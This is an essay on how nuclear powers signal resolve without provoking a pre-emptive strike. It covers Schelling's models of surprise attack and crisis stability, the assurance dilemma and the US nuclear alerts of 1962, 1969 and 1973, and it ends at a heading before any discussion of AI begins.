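# How nuclear powers signal without provoking attack, and how AI could change it

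## Why a threat of retaliation can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. None of the nine states that have these weapons can reliably shoot down a large missile attack, so each depends on its rivals believing that retaliation would hurt them more than an attack could benefit them. A nuclear state therefore needs to show that it can retaliate and that it would. It does this through signals, which are statements or visible military acts intended to change what a rival believes about its intentions or resolve. It may declare that a border is a vital interest, put bombers in the air, drive missile launchers out of their garrisons into the countryside, or raise its alert level. Alert levels describe how ready nuclear forces are for use, and range from peacetime routine to readiness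 for immediate launch.

A state threatening retaliation may do many of the same things as a state preparing to attack. A rival that sees launchers leaving their garrisons has to decide, perhaps within hours, whether this is a warning or the first stage of an attack. If it believes an attack is coming, it has a reason to strike first, which strategists call pre-emption.

### Weapons that survive

The most important attack to deter is a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. If a first strike would succeed, the victim's threat to retaliate is empty, and both sides know it. Deterrence therefore requires a second-strike force, nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike and hit back. States have built such forces by burying missiles in hardened silos, keeping launchers on the move and sending missiles to sea in submarines.

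The economist Thomas Schelling made this problem the centre of his account of deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described two evenly matched gunfighters with pistols. Whoever shoots first lives, so each has a reason to shoot. If both could count on living long enough to fire back with steady aim, neither would gain by shooting first. Schelling wanted a nuclear balance in which both sides could count on being able to retaliate. Comparing the number of weapons can be misleading, because 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 of which a tenth would survive.

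Schelling concluded that a weapon that can kill people but cannot hit the other side's missiles is defensive, because it gives its owner no motive to strike first. He also concluded that larger arsenals can be safer than small ones. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the other side, and the victim needs about 100 survivors for an adequate reply. To leave fewer than that, the attacker needs a little over 200 missiles against 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800, because each further halving of the survivors takes another missile for each original target. Schelling called this too simplified to be much of an argument for arms races, but it does show that cutting numbers and removing the temptation to strike first are different aims.

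Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a severe crisis.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for RAND, the American research institute that advised the Air Force, begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would like to leave, and the householder would like him to go. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or may think the other expects him to shoot. Either could then fire in self-defence, even if the other was thinking only of self-defence too. Schelling asked whether two rational players who understand this predicament could still be driven to attack by their expectations about each other.

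His first answer was closer to no than the story suggests. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, so both sides prefer peace to winning. He then gave each side a known probability of attacking when it should not, through madness, a mistake or a misjudged set of preferences. A small probability does not grow as each side worries about the other's worry. With a probability of 0.2 on each side, holding back is worth 0.64, while attacking a rival that intends to hold back is worth 0.4, so both hold back. With 0.8 on each side, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack and end with nothing. Second-guessing adds no danger unless at least one side's probability exceeds 0.5, in which case both attack at once.

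Schelling found that nervousness can snowball, whereas a risk that both sides can see and measure does not. Frightened men are more likely to shoot, and each grows more frightened when he sees the other's fear. A government can behave the same way without losing its nerve, because of how warning systems work. A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening, and with the same equipment, reducing the first error increases the second. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly require less evidence before it responds, which raises the chance that it launches by mistake. Its rival, now in greater danger, also requires less evidence, and this increases the danger to the first government. These adjustments follow the same arithmetic as the multiplier in Keynesian economics, in which Schelling had trained. Depending on how strongly each side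 reacts, they either settle at a new, higher level of risk or keep growing.

Both sides would often do better if their systems were less quick to launch. An agreement to make them so is hard to enforce because it would largely govern how long each side decides to wait for certainty, which inspectors cannot observe. Schelling suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other side's warning system.

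### A threshold for striking first

A smaller model makes it easier to see what an alert does. It is an illustration and its numbers are invented.

Take a state that fears an attack and gives it a probability p. If it strikes first, it suffers a loss L1, mostly from whatever weapons the rival has left to fire back. If it waits and the rival strikes, it suffers a larger loss, L2. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. Waiting then costs p × L2 on average, and striking costs L1 whatever the rival was going to do. A state that only compares losses strikes when p × L2 is greater than L1, which is to say when

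p > L1 / L2.

With L1 = 60 and L2 = 100, the threshold is 0.6, so the state must think an attack is more than 60% likely before it pre-empts. If it gets better at finding and hitting the rival's launchers, fewer survive to retaliate, and L1 falls to 20. The threshold then drops to 0.2, so a much weaker suspicion is enough for the state to pre-empt, even though neither side's intentions have changed.

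The rule is a special case of one in Schelling's footnotes, in which a state compares the odds of being attacked, p/(1 − p), with the loss from attacking in error divided by the loss from failing to attack in error. Here the first loss is L1 and the second is L2 − L1, which gives the same threshold.

Suppose country A raises its alert level and disperses its missiles while country B watches. This raises B's p, because it looks like preparation for an attack. It also raises B's L1, because dispersed missiles are harder to destroy and more of them would survive to retaliate. B starts at p = 0.1 and L1 = 20, and L2 stays at 100.

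| Situation | B's p | B's L1 | Threshold | Average cost of waiting | B's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before A's alert | 0.1 | 20 | 0.2 | 10 | Wait |
| A's dispersed missiles are hard to find | 0.3 | 50 | 0.5 | 30 | Wait |
| B can still find A's missiles | 0.3 | 20 | 0.2 | 30 | Strike |

B is equally frightened in the last two rows. If A's missiles really are hidden, the alert makes war less attractive to B. Striking is now worse than waiting by 20, compared with 10 before the alert. If B can still track the missiles, the alert has frightened B without protecting A, and B strikes.

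The good case can temporarily become the bad one while the launchers are moving. B's fear may rise as soon as they set out, but its L1 rises only once they reach places where B cannot find them.

The model takes p as given, but B's estimate of it depends on what B thinks A fears, which was Schelling's subject. The model also assumes that a leader would start a nuclear war just because the expected loss from attacking was lower than the expected loss from waiting. Most leaders would presumably need a much stronger reason, and waiting has benefits the model omits, such as the chance that the crisis ends. The model is useful for showing which factors push B toward or away from attacking, but for little else.

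### How threats become believable

A threat of retaliation must be credible as well as backed by weapons that would survive an attack. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, treats credibility as the central problem of nuclear deterrence. Once both sides have second-strike forces, a state that carries out its nuclear threat brings about its own destruction, so its adversary has reason to doubt the threat.

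One remedy is for a state to tie its own hands, so that backing down later would be damaging or impossible. Leaders do this by making public commitments that they would be shamed for breaking. The United States did it by stationing troops in Europe, where a Soviet attack would have killed Americans and drawn their country in whether or not it wished to fight. A machine that launched without further orders would make backing down harder still. Another remedy is to spend heavily in advance, for example by mobilising an army or moving a fleet. The money is gone whatever happens next, so a state that was bluffing would be less willing to spend it. Raising the alert level can work in both ways.

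Neither remedy fully answers the question about suicide. Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising the shared risk of war so that the other side backs down. He compared it to two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where the ground is loose, and the one who minds the danger more will ask to stop. Similarly, a state that could never plausibly choose nuclear war may still be able to start something that could get out of control, such as a limited war or a confrontation at sea.

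Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run to prevail. If both sides knew which was more resolute, there would be no crisis, because the less resolute state would expect to lose and would give way before running any risk. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. Even states that are not reckless and hate the risk may raise it step by step, because giving way looks slightly worse.

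Where does the risk come from, if leaders still decide whether to launch? Schelling looked outside the leader's control, to chance. Pauly and McDermott (2022/23), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, object that this leaves out the person who decides. An accident does not start a nuclear war until somebody chooses how to respond to it. They name three sources of risk:

- **Accidents.** A warning shot goes astray or two aircraft collide. Leaders can make such events likelier by putting more forces on alert and operating them close to the enemy. The choice of what to do next remains.
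- **Self-control.** The leader still decides, but in panic or rage, or on a false alarm, or after misreading what the enemy intends.
- **Control of others.** A commander with authority to fire uses it, or someone fires without authority. In a limited war the adversary, too, has a say in whether the fighting turns nuclear.

Pauly and McDermott's argument relies mainly on the fact that people on both sides are known to be capable of anger and mistakes, so a threat that no calculating person would carry out can still frighten. They offer this as a theory with illustrations, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does. Powell had argued earlier that if both forces are invulnerable and leaders stay in control, little is left to chance, because the final step would still require an irrational act. Pauly and McDermott accept that premise but answer that irrational acts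 are quite ordinary under stress.

They also draw on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described a bias that matters a good deal for alerts. Leaders tend to see the other side as more unified and better controlled than it is, though they know how disorderly their own government can be. When an aircraft strays off course, its own commanders may know it was an accident, but the rival can see it as part of a plan. In the model, such an accident raises p but doesn't change L1.

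### The promise inside the threat

Every deterrent threat contains an assurance, which is a promise not to attack the rival if it holds back. Without that promise, the rival has no reason to hold back, because doing so won't keep it safe. Schelling pointed out that a nuclear state with too great a capacity for surprise attack may lead its rival to strike first, for fear that the promise is worthless.

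Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, argues that the steps a state takes to make its threat more credible also make its promise of restraint less credible. He calls this the assurance dilemma, and set it out in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) and then in a book, *The Art of Coercion* (2025). For example, massing troops on a border is good evidence that a state is willing to attack, but it gives the other side little reason to believe the troops will go home if the state gets its way.

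Pauly notes that American threats have worked 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts, although few targets can have doubted American power. The low success rate alone proves little about whether threats fail for lack of assurance, since governments make threats mostly in hard cases. His case studies are stronger evidence. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with weapons inspectors or sanctions without them. He saw no way to make the punishment stop, so he had no reason to comply. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after American and British negotiators worked to persuade Muammar Qaddafi that they would not attack him if he did. Eight years later their air forces helped to overthrow him. Iran is a harder case for Pauly to explain, because it scaled back its weapons work in 2003 under the threat of force although nobody had tried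 to reassure it. He replies that the concession was partial, and that a target will accept a less credible promise when the threatened punishment is severe.

All of this concerns compellence, which means making a state do something, and the targets were much weaker than the states threatening them. Deterrence only requires the rival to stay as it is. The promise to leave it alone if it does so is usually easier to believe, because the threatening state has already left it alone for years and need only continue. An alert weakens that evidence because, while it lasts, the state is visibly no longer acting as it did in peacetime.

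There is experimental evidence that power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents took the role of a policy adviser in an imagined 2025 crisis, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam or had gone back to press for more.

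When China was the stronger side, respondents found its threat more credible, by about 0.4 on a five-point scale, and its assurance less credible, by about 0.18. On balance, greater power still made them more willing to give way, because the threat gained more credibility than the assurance lost. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about 0.34 and had no measurable effect on belief in the threat. It also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand.

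The experiment supports this mechanism, but the effects were modest, the respondents were members of the public, and the scenario involved threats of provocations at sea, which are far less serious than a nuclear strike. Cebul and colleagues argue that the effects should run in the same direction for officials, and a subset of respondents chosen to resemble policymakers gave similar results. These results can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be in a president's office during a nuclear alert.

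### Resolve or reassurance

Strategists have long disagreed about which half of the message matters more. One school holds that wars come from perceived weakness. An aggressor probes, meets no resistance and goes further, until it crosses a line that its opponent will fight for. Powell's analysis offers a careful version of this argument. If uncertainty about resolve produces crises, then making resolve plain should prevent them, and a state that hides its determination to seem friendly may invite the test it wanted to avoid.

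The other school starts from the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make its neighbours less safe, and they respond in kind. Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), described the spiral that can result. Each side knows that its own measures are defensive, assumes the other side knows this too, and so reads the other's countermeasures as proof of hostility. Firmness then adds to the fear driving the conflict.

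The two schools mostly disagree about the rival's motives. A show of strength gives a government looking for an easy gain more to lose by attacking, but it makes a government that already fears an attack think one is more likely. A government in a crisis seldom knows which kind of rival it faces, and the rival may be both, greedy about the disputed territory and frightened about its missiles. Governments therefore have reason to prefer signals that work on either kind. Making one's own forces harder to destroy comes closest, because it reduces the reward for both aggression and pre-emption, provided the rival can see that the forces are being hidden rather than prepared to fire.

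Schelling noticed that brinkmanship through American alerts might deter the Soviet Union because the alerts made an accidental war more likely. Moscow could see that tension and readiness rose whenever it misbehaved, and might behave better as a result. Yet in his chapter on surprise attack, Schelling treated the same rise in readiness as a danger to be reduced. Jervis pointed out this inconsistency in 1993. He noted that Schelling worried about inadvertent war and wanted each side to reassure the other when writing about arms control, but worried about looking weak when writing about deterrence.

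### Doubts about "stability"

The historian Francis Gavin quotes that remark as part of a wider case against the concept of stability. Stability became the dominant idea in American arms control soon after Schelling's paper. Around the same time, Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND colleague, argued that the balance of terror was delicate and that keeping the ability to retaliate secure took continual effort. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty put the idea of stability into law by limiting defences so that each side would remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation. Yet *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin 2026) shows that no agreed definition ever emerged. "Stability" became "strategic stability", "crisis stability" came into use alongside it, and few people explained how the terms were related.

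His next objection is that the United States never wanted stability alone. It had promised to defend allies who faced larger Soviet armies, and a promise to use nuclear weapons first on their behalf is hard to believe from a country that accepts its own complete vulnerability. So it kept buying counterforce weapons, which are suited to attacking the rival's nuclear forces and their command systems. These weapons lower L1. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling himself sent President Kennedy a memorandum that treated nuclear strikes as a way to send messages and manage risk. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, thought this was foolish. If one side fired three weapons, the other might fire six, and then the first would fire twelve, until somebody concluded that a first strike was sensible.

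Gavin also thinks the idea rests on bad history. American demands on Japan had made war likely well before December 1941, but early strategists treated Pearl Harbor as an attack out of the blue. Most historians now see the First World War as the outcome of deliberate political choices, but those strategists thought mobilisation timetables had started it in July 1914 against everyone's wishes. On this view, political settlements matter more for keeping the peace than the technical character of the weapons. The quarrel over Berlin, for example, subsided in 1963 through a tacit bargain that kept West Germany non-nuclear, at a time when the United States had a large nuclear advantage.

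This is a strong argument against explaining the whole Cold War by the survivability of missiles, but a weaker reason to stop worrying about pre-emption. Nuclear powers have faced each other in a severe crisis only a handful of times, so the absence of an accidental nuclear war is weak evidence in either direction. Schelling compared this to Russian roulette, where a player who survives one pull of the trigger has not learned that the game is safe. Crisis stability in its narrow sense is also a more modest idea than the one Gavin criticizes. It concerns whether, once politics has brought two nuclear states to the edge of war, either would gain by firing first. That can matter even if wars do not usually begin by mistake and weapons matter no more than politics.

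## The American nuclear alerts of 1962, 1969 and 1973

Three times between 1962 and 1973, American leaders raised the readiness of their nuclear forces to influence Soviet actions. In 1962 they wanted Soviet missiles out of Cuba. In 1969 they apparently wanted Moscow to put pressure on North Vietnam, and in 1973 they wanted to keep Soviet troops out of Egypt. The alerts differed in visibility. The 1962 alert was hard for Moscow to miss. President Richard Nixon hid the 1969 alert from the public and from America's allies, and the generals who carried it out did not know its purpose. In 1973 officials hoped the Soviets would notice the alert without the American public finding out, but it was on the radio by morning.

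### The DEFCON scale

The United States often put its nuclear forces on alert in the 1950s, for example during the Suez crisis of 1956 and when it sent marines to Lebanon in 1958. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), based on government records the Washington research institute obtained, describes an almost reflexive reliance on shows of force. The armed services had no common scale of readiness until 1959. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3*, muddled communications between American and Canadian forces during a joint air-defence exercise called Top Hand led the two countries to agree on five "defense conditions", or DEFCONs. A lower number means greater readiness.

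| Level | Meaning | What it involved for the nuclear bombers and missiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Peacetime | Lowest readiness |
| 4 | Closer intelligence watch | The usual level for much of the Cold War, with some bombers armed and fuelled on the ground |
| 3 | Medium readiness | Crews return to base, more bombers take on weapons and fuel, missile officers get out their launch keys |
| 2 | One step from general war | In 1962, more than 1,400 bombers ready, dozens of them in the air at any moment |
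| 1 | War imminent | No known use |

Most of the visible change involved bombers. Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, kept some bombers on ground alert every day. To add another, ground crews fuelled it and loaded its nuclear bombs, and the flight crew brought aboard a secret folder of war orders. SAC called this "generating" the aircraft. Each bomber joined the alert as soon as it was ready, so the force took hours or days to fully reach a higher alert level. Commanders could then disperse bombers to other airfields, or keep some flying so a surprise attack could not catch them on the runway.

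Missile crews had less to do. Bruce Blair was a launch officer in an underground capsule in Montana when SAC went to DEFCON 3 in 1973. He and his partner checked that the blast doors were shut, opened their safes, and laid the launch keys and authentication codes on the console. He told Smithsonian that this saved a little time, since an officer might forget the combination to his safe, and that it put the men in the right frame of mind. Blair (2020) recalled in *Loose Cannons* that they then strapped themselves into their chairs and waited for the order to fire that hundreds of hours in simulators had taught them to expect.

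Smithsonian counts only four worldwide increases in the DEFCON level: in May 1960, after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev walked out of a summit over an American spy flight; in 1962; in 1973; and on 11 September 2001. None went beyond DEFCON 3, although Strategic Air Command alone went to DEFCON 2 in 1962. The 1969 alert, which the Pentagon ran as a "readiness test", is not among the four.

### Cuba, October 1962

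On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He declared a naval blockade and warned that if anyone fired a missile from Cuba at a country in the Americas, the United States would retaliate in full against the Soviet Union. American forces went to DEFCON 3 that evening. Strategic Air Command (SAC) went to DEFCON 2 on 24 October, as the blockade took effect.

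*Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the archivist William Burr, summarises Strategic Air Command's own secret account. Burr dates the move to DEFCON 2 to within hours of Kennedy's speech, which is probably too early. By 24 October the command had 145 missiles and 1,436 bombers ready to attack the Soviet Union, with some 2,900 nuclear weapons between them. At any moment 65 of the bombers were in the air, fully armed. The force stayed on high alert until 24 November, almost four weeks after Khrushchev agreed to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

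Military planners recommended on 22 October that SAC start its airborne flights quietly and gradually, so that the wider preparations would not be apparent until Kennedy had spoken. After the speech, SAC made much less effort to hide its preparations from Moscow. General Thomas Power, its commander, broadcast a message about the alert over open, unscrambled radio, according to a history blog, JFK+50's *We Stood Eyeball to Eyeball* (2015). He seems to have done so on his own initiative. The message was fairly careful, asking crews for calm judgement and telling anyone unsure what to do to contact headquarters if there was time. The Pentagon did not tell the American public until 29 November that missile crews had been on "maximum" alert, according to a news report of that day reproduced in Real Time 1960s' *Air Force Missile Crews Went on Maximum Alert During Cuban Crisis*.

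It is harder to establish what reached Khrushchev. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, report that Soviet military intelligence in Washington intercepted the order putting SAC on nuclear alert. Soviet forces were on alert for nearly the same 30 days as American forces, but Burr and Kimball (2022) judge in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* that the Soviet alert never reached as high a level.

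Western leaders held back some steps for fear of appearing to prepare for war. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, refused to support a NATO alert and remarked that mobilisation had sometimes caused a war. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander, agreed. Kennedy worried that the crews of American Jupiter missiles in Turkey might fire if Soviet forces attacked them. He insisted on new instructions to wait for his authority, even though officials assured him that standing orders already required this. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. American plans called for an attack on the missile site in such a case, but Kennedy postponed the attack.

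Accidents still happened, and the political scientist Scott Sagan collected them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On 25 October a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong klaxon sounded, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles. An officer had to drive onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them taking off. The next day a crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a long-range missile on a previously scheduled test, although the Air Force had just fitted nuclear warheads to other missiles there. On 28 October a test tape got mixed up with the live display at a radar station in New Jersey, and operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida.

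The worst of these episodes came on 27 October, when another U-2 pilot, on an air-sampling flight to the North Pole, got lost and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to escort him home. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried nuclear missiles. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

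The alert did not cause the pilot to lose his way, and the missile test had been scheduled before the crisis began. But in an ordinary week, a rival would probably treat a lost aircraft as an accident. In the threshold model of the previous section, the alert had already raised p, the rival's estimate that an attack was coming, and each stray event then raised it a little more. At Volk Field and over Alaska, the alert also changed the weapons the pilots were carrying.

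### The secret alert of October 1969

Nixon had been vice president in 1953, when the Eisenhower administration believed that veiled nuclear threats had helped end the Korean War. Burr and Kimball doubt that they did, since it is unclear whether the messages reached Beijing or whether anyone there understood them as nuclear threats. Nixon nevertheless came to the presidency believing in what he called the "madman theory", which held that if the other side thought he might do something wildly excessive, it would give way to a threat that a sane man would not carry out. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later described this as pushing so many chips into the pot that the other side would think the Americans might be crazy.

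Nixon wanted Soviet help to get out of Vietnam. He told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the Soviet Union supplied 85 per cent of North Vietnam's weapons, so he thought Moscow could make Hanoi bargain. In September 1969 he made a prearranged telephone call to Kissinger while Kissinger was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, so that Kissinger could pass on a warning that the train had left the station. Nixon had plans to escalate the war that autumn but dropped them because he feared uproar at home. In early October he ordered a nuclear alert.

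*Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) reconstructed the 1969 operation from a Pentagon file that the National Security Archive had spent eight years trying to get. For nearly three weeks, American bombers stood at higher readiness. Units cancelled training flights and kept radio silence. The Navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could, manoeuvred warships from the Gulf of Aden to the Sea of Japan, and shadowed Soviet merchant ships on their way to North Vietnam. Strategic Air Command (SAC) then sent nuclear-armed bombers to circle over Alaska on 18-hour flights. The Air Force had stopped flying such patrols routinely in 1968, after a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs aboard crashed near Thule in Greenland. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, ended the operation on 30 October.

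The White House had asked for measures that Soviet intelligence would notice but that would not alarm Soviet leaders. This was an odd request, because if an alert influences a rival by making war more likely, it is unclear how an alert that doesn't alarm the rival could work.

The order also changed a good deal as it passed down the chain of command. According to Sagan, in a press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016), the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, made excuses about exercises and readiness, hoping Nixon would forget about the order. Nixon did not, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Earle Wheeler, then cabled the regional commanders that "higher authority" wanted to test their readiness for a possible confrontation with the Soviet Union. No one expected a confrontation, and the reference to one soon disappeared from the cables. Wheeler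 also invited the commanders to suggest measures, so they helped design the signal without knowing what it was meant to convey.

Some of the officers' changes to the 1969 alert made it safer. Admiral John McCain, the commander in the Pacific, proposed pursuing submarine contacts more actively but advised against extra reconnaissance flights near Soviet territory because of the danger to the aircraft. Pentagon planners had also ruled out such flights. But *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Sagan and Suri, 2003) found that officers resisted or ignored some of the president's orders, carried out others only in part, and eagerly carried out those that served their own organisations' interests. It describes the alert as only "loosely coupled" to what Nixon had ordered.

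Moscow noticed at least part of the 1969 alert. Wheeler reported that the Soviet navy had spotted the American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and the Joint Chiefs recommended keeping them there. When Dobrynin asked to see Nixon, Kissinger was hopeful and talked of a "big break" on Vietnam. But Dobrynin showed no sign of knowing or caring about the alert, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*. The Soviet Union gave no help, and North Vietnam conceded nothing. Burr and Kimball argue that Nixon had greatly overestimated Moscow's influence over Hanoi. They add that the alert may have looked pointless because the superpowers were not in a crisis.

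All this assumes that the alert was about Vietnam. The best evidence for that is a diary entry of 17 October by Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, who recorded Kissinger saying that he had "signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. Yet *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2011) reports that the State Department historians who edited the classified record found no definitive explanation. Nixon may instead have wanted to discourage a Soviet attack on China, after the two countries fought border clashes that year. If so, it would be harder to call the alert a failure, because the attack never came, though Moscow had other reasons not to start that war. The Vietnam explanation looks more likely because of the diary. Still, if historians with access to the secret files could not determine what the alert was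 meant to convey, Soviet analysts watching ships and bombers had little chance of working it out.

### The night of 24 October 1973

*The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, describes the third alert in detail. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October. By 24 October Israeli forces had trapped Egypt's Third Army, about 20,000 men, beside the Suez Canal, in breach of a ceasefire that Kissinger had negotiated in Moscow. Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, had privately told the Israelis that a short delay in observing the ceasefire would be acceptable.

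At 9.35 that evening, Dobrynin read him a letter from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together. If the United States refused, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". American intelligence knew that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. Soviet aircraft had also stopped flying arms to Egypt, which might mean the Soviets were preparing them to carry troops.

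Kissinger and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, met a handful of officials in the White House at about 10.40. Nixon was in bed. The Watergate scandal had left him distraught, and Burr and Kimball say he was drunk. At 11.41 Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ordered American forces around the world to DEFCON 3. Schlesinger later said the message was "We are quite capable of reacting". The group feared the Soviets might not notice the alert in time, so it ordered an aircraft carrier into the Mediterranean, warned the 82nd Airborne Division to prepare for deployment, and recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam.

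Kissinger also hoped to keep the alert from the public, and Moorer assured him that this was possible. Schlesinger was amazed, because the air defence forces were largely reservists and thousands of families were about to get telephone calls. Kissinger learned from the radio the next morning that the alert was public knowledge around the world. Washington had consulted only Britain among its NATO allies, and the others were furious.

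The Soviets detected the alert at once, but White House officials had misread Brezhnev. He had added the threat to his letter himself, though they suspected that hardliners had forced him to write it. The threat was a bluff to push the Americans into enforcing the ceasefire with him, and he had no serious plan to send troops. He suspected, correctly, that Kissinger had encouraged the Israelis to go on fighting. Kissinger and Schlesinger also meant the alert to show that a president weakened by Watergate could still act, but the Kremlin barely understood the scandal, so Soviet leaders had not doubted this. Some members of the Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, wanted to mobilise in response. Brezhnev refused, saying, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first."

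The news agency JTA reported another explanation, from CIA briefings declassified in 2016. American intelligence had detected a Soviet ship that it suspected of carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. The ship may have added to the alarm, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason, because officials at the meeting talked about Soviet airborne troops and transport aircraft, according to the Pentagon historians' account.

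The 1973 alert added little to the readiness of American intercontinental missiles. The National Security Archive found that 99.5 per cent of them were on high alert during it, but they stood close to full readiness on ordinary days. Strategic Air Command chose not to bring back five missile sites in Wyoming that it was about to hand over to contractors for modernisation. The American fleet in the Mediterranean was already "nose to nose" with Soviet warships, as one of its pilots told Smithsonian. His job was to circle over the Soviet ships and report any missile launch, if possible before the missile killed him.

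Most of the change was in the bomber force, and it did not go smoothly. Strategic Air Command's *Chronology Middle East Crisis* (1973) records that on 25 October a workman repairing a klaxon at the softball field of Kincheloe Air Force Base, in Michigan, accidentally set off the bomber crews' klaxon. The crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines before the command post called them back. At a base in New Hampshire, a two-man crew got less than two hours' sleep in 36 hours, because the rules required each man to keep the other and their secret war orders in sight until the bomber was ready.

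SAC also had too few generals to fill all its posts, according to Strategic Air Command (1974). Its plan required some to stand by in aircraft that could take over if an attack destroyed headquarters. The generals meant for Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota stayed at their normal stations, on call by telephone. SAC's operations chief concluded that their absence would have hampered the launch of bombers and backup command aircraft from Ellsworth. If so, this part of the alert was less formidable than it looked from outside.

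### Whether the risk did the work

Brinkmanship implies that alerts work because they are dangerous. The strongest evidence for this comes from 1962. Burr and Kimball argue that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted war, and that the danger of a miscalculation or an accident pushed both towards a settlement. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the American bombers and land-based missiles today, describes the role of Strategic Air Command (SAC) more positively, crediting it with helping to prevent the crisis from escalating.

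The timing only partly supports either claim. The historian Michael Dobbs has shown that Soviet ships carrying missiles turned back on 23 October, the day before SAC went to DEFCON 2. On 25 October, Khrushchev first proposed to his colleagues that they withdraw the missiles, so the alert could have influenced that decision. But he also faced a much larger American nuclear arsenal and an invasion force gathering close to Cuba. In return for the withdrawal, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

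Fear clearly affected both Kennedy and Khrushchev, but much of it came from the blockade, the shot-down U-2 and the prospect of an invasion, and nobody has found a way to measure how much the alert added. A state that raises a shared risk feels the risk too, and Kennedy gave up missiles that he had not meant to bargain over when he announced the blockade.

After the 1973 alert, Kissinger telephoned Schlesinger to say it had succeeded. No Soviet troops had landed in Egypt, but if Brezhnev was bluffing, none would have landed anyway. Burr and Kimball call the alert an overreaction. It is also unclear which side backed down. The Soviet Union wanted the ceasefire to hold and Egypt's Third Army to survive. On 25 October the UN Security Council called for a lasting ceasefire, and the Third Army was not destroyed.

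Kissinger and Schlesinger can fairly reply that they could not have known Brezhnev's intentions at the time. Seven Soviet divisions were on alert and his letter contained a threat, so the American alert was perhaps sensible insurance. But its consequences depended on how Brezhnev responded. If he had taken his colleagues' advice to mobilise, both superpowers would have been mobilising over a threat he had never meant to carry out.

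The 1969 alert comes closest to testing what happens when a state tries to signal without risk. It had no visible effect, and some of the danger remained because the bombers over Alaska carried real weapons. Sagan and Suri called the result the "worst of all worlds", both ineffective and dangerous.

Leaders are poor judges of whether their own threats worked. In 1956 Khrushchev sent Britain a crude nuclear threat over Suez when London was already calling off its invasion of Egypt, and he became convinced that such threats succeed. Eisenhower's circle, including Nixon, had drawn the same lesson from Korea. A government that raises an alert and then sees the crisis end will naturally connect the two. This may be one reason why officials in Washington continued to believe in alerts on such thin evidence.

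### What an alert sets in motion

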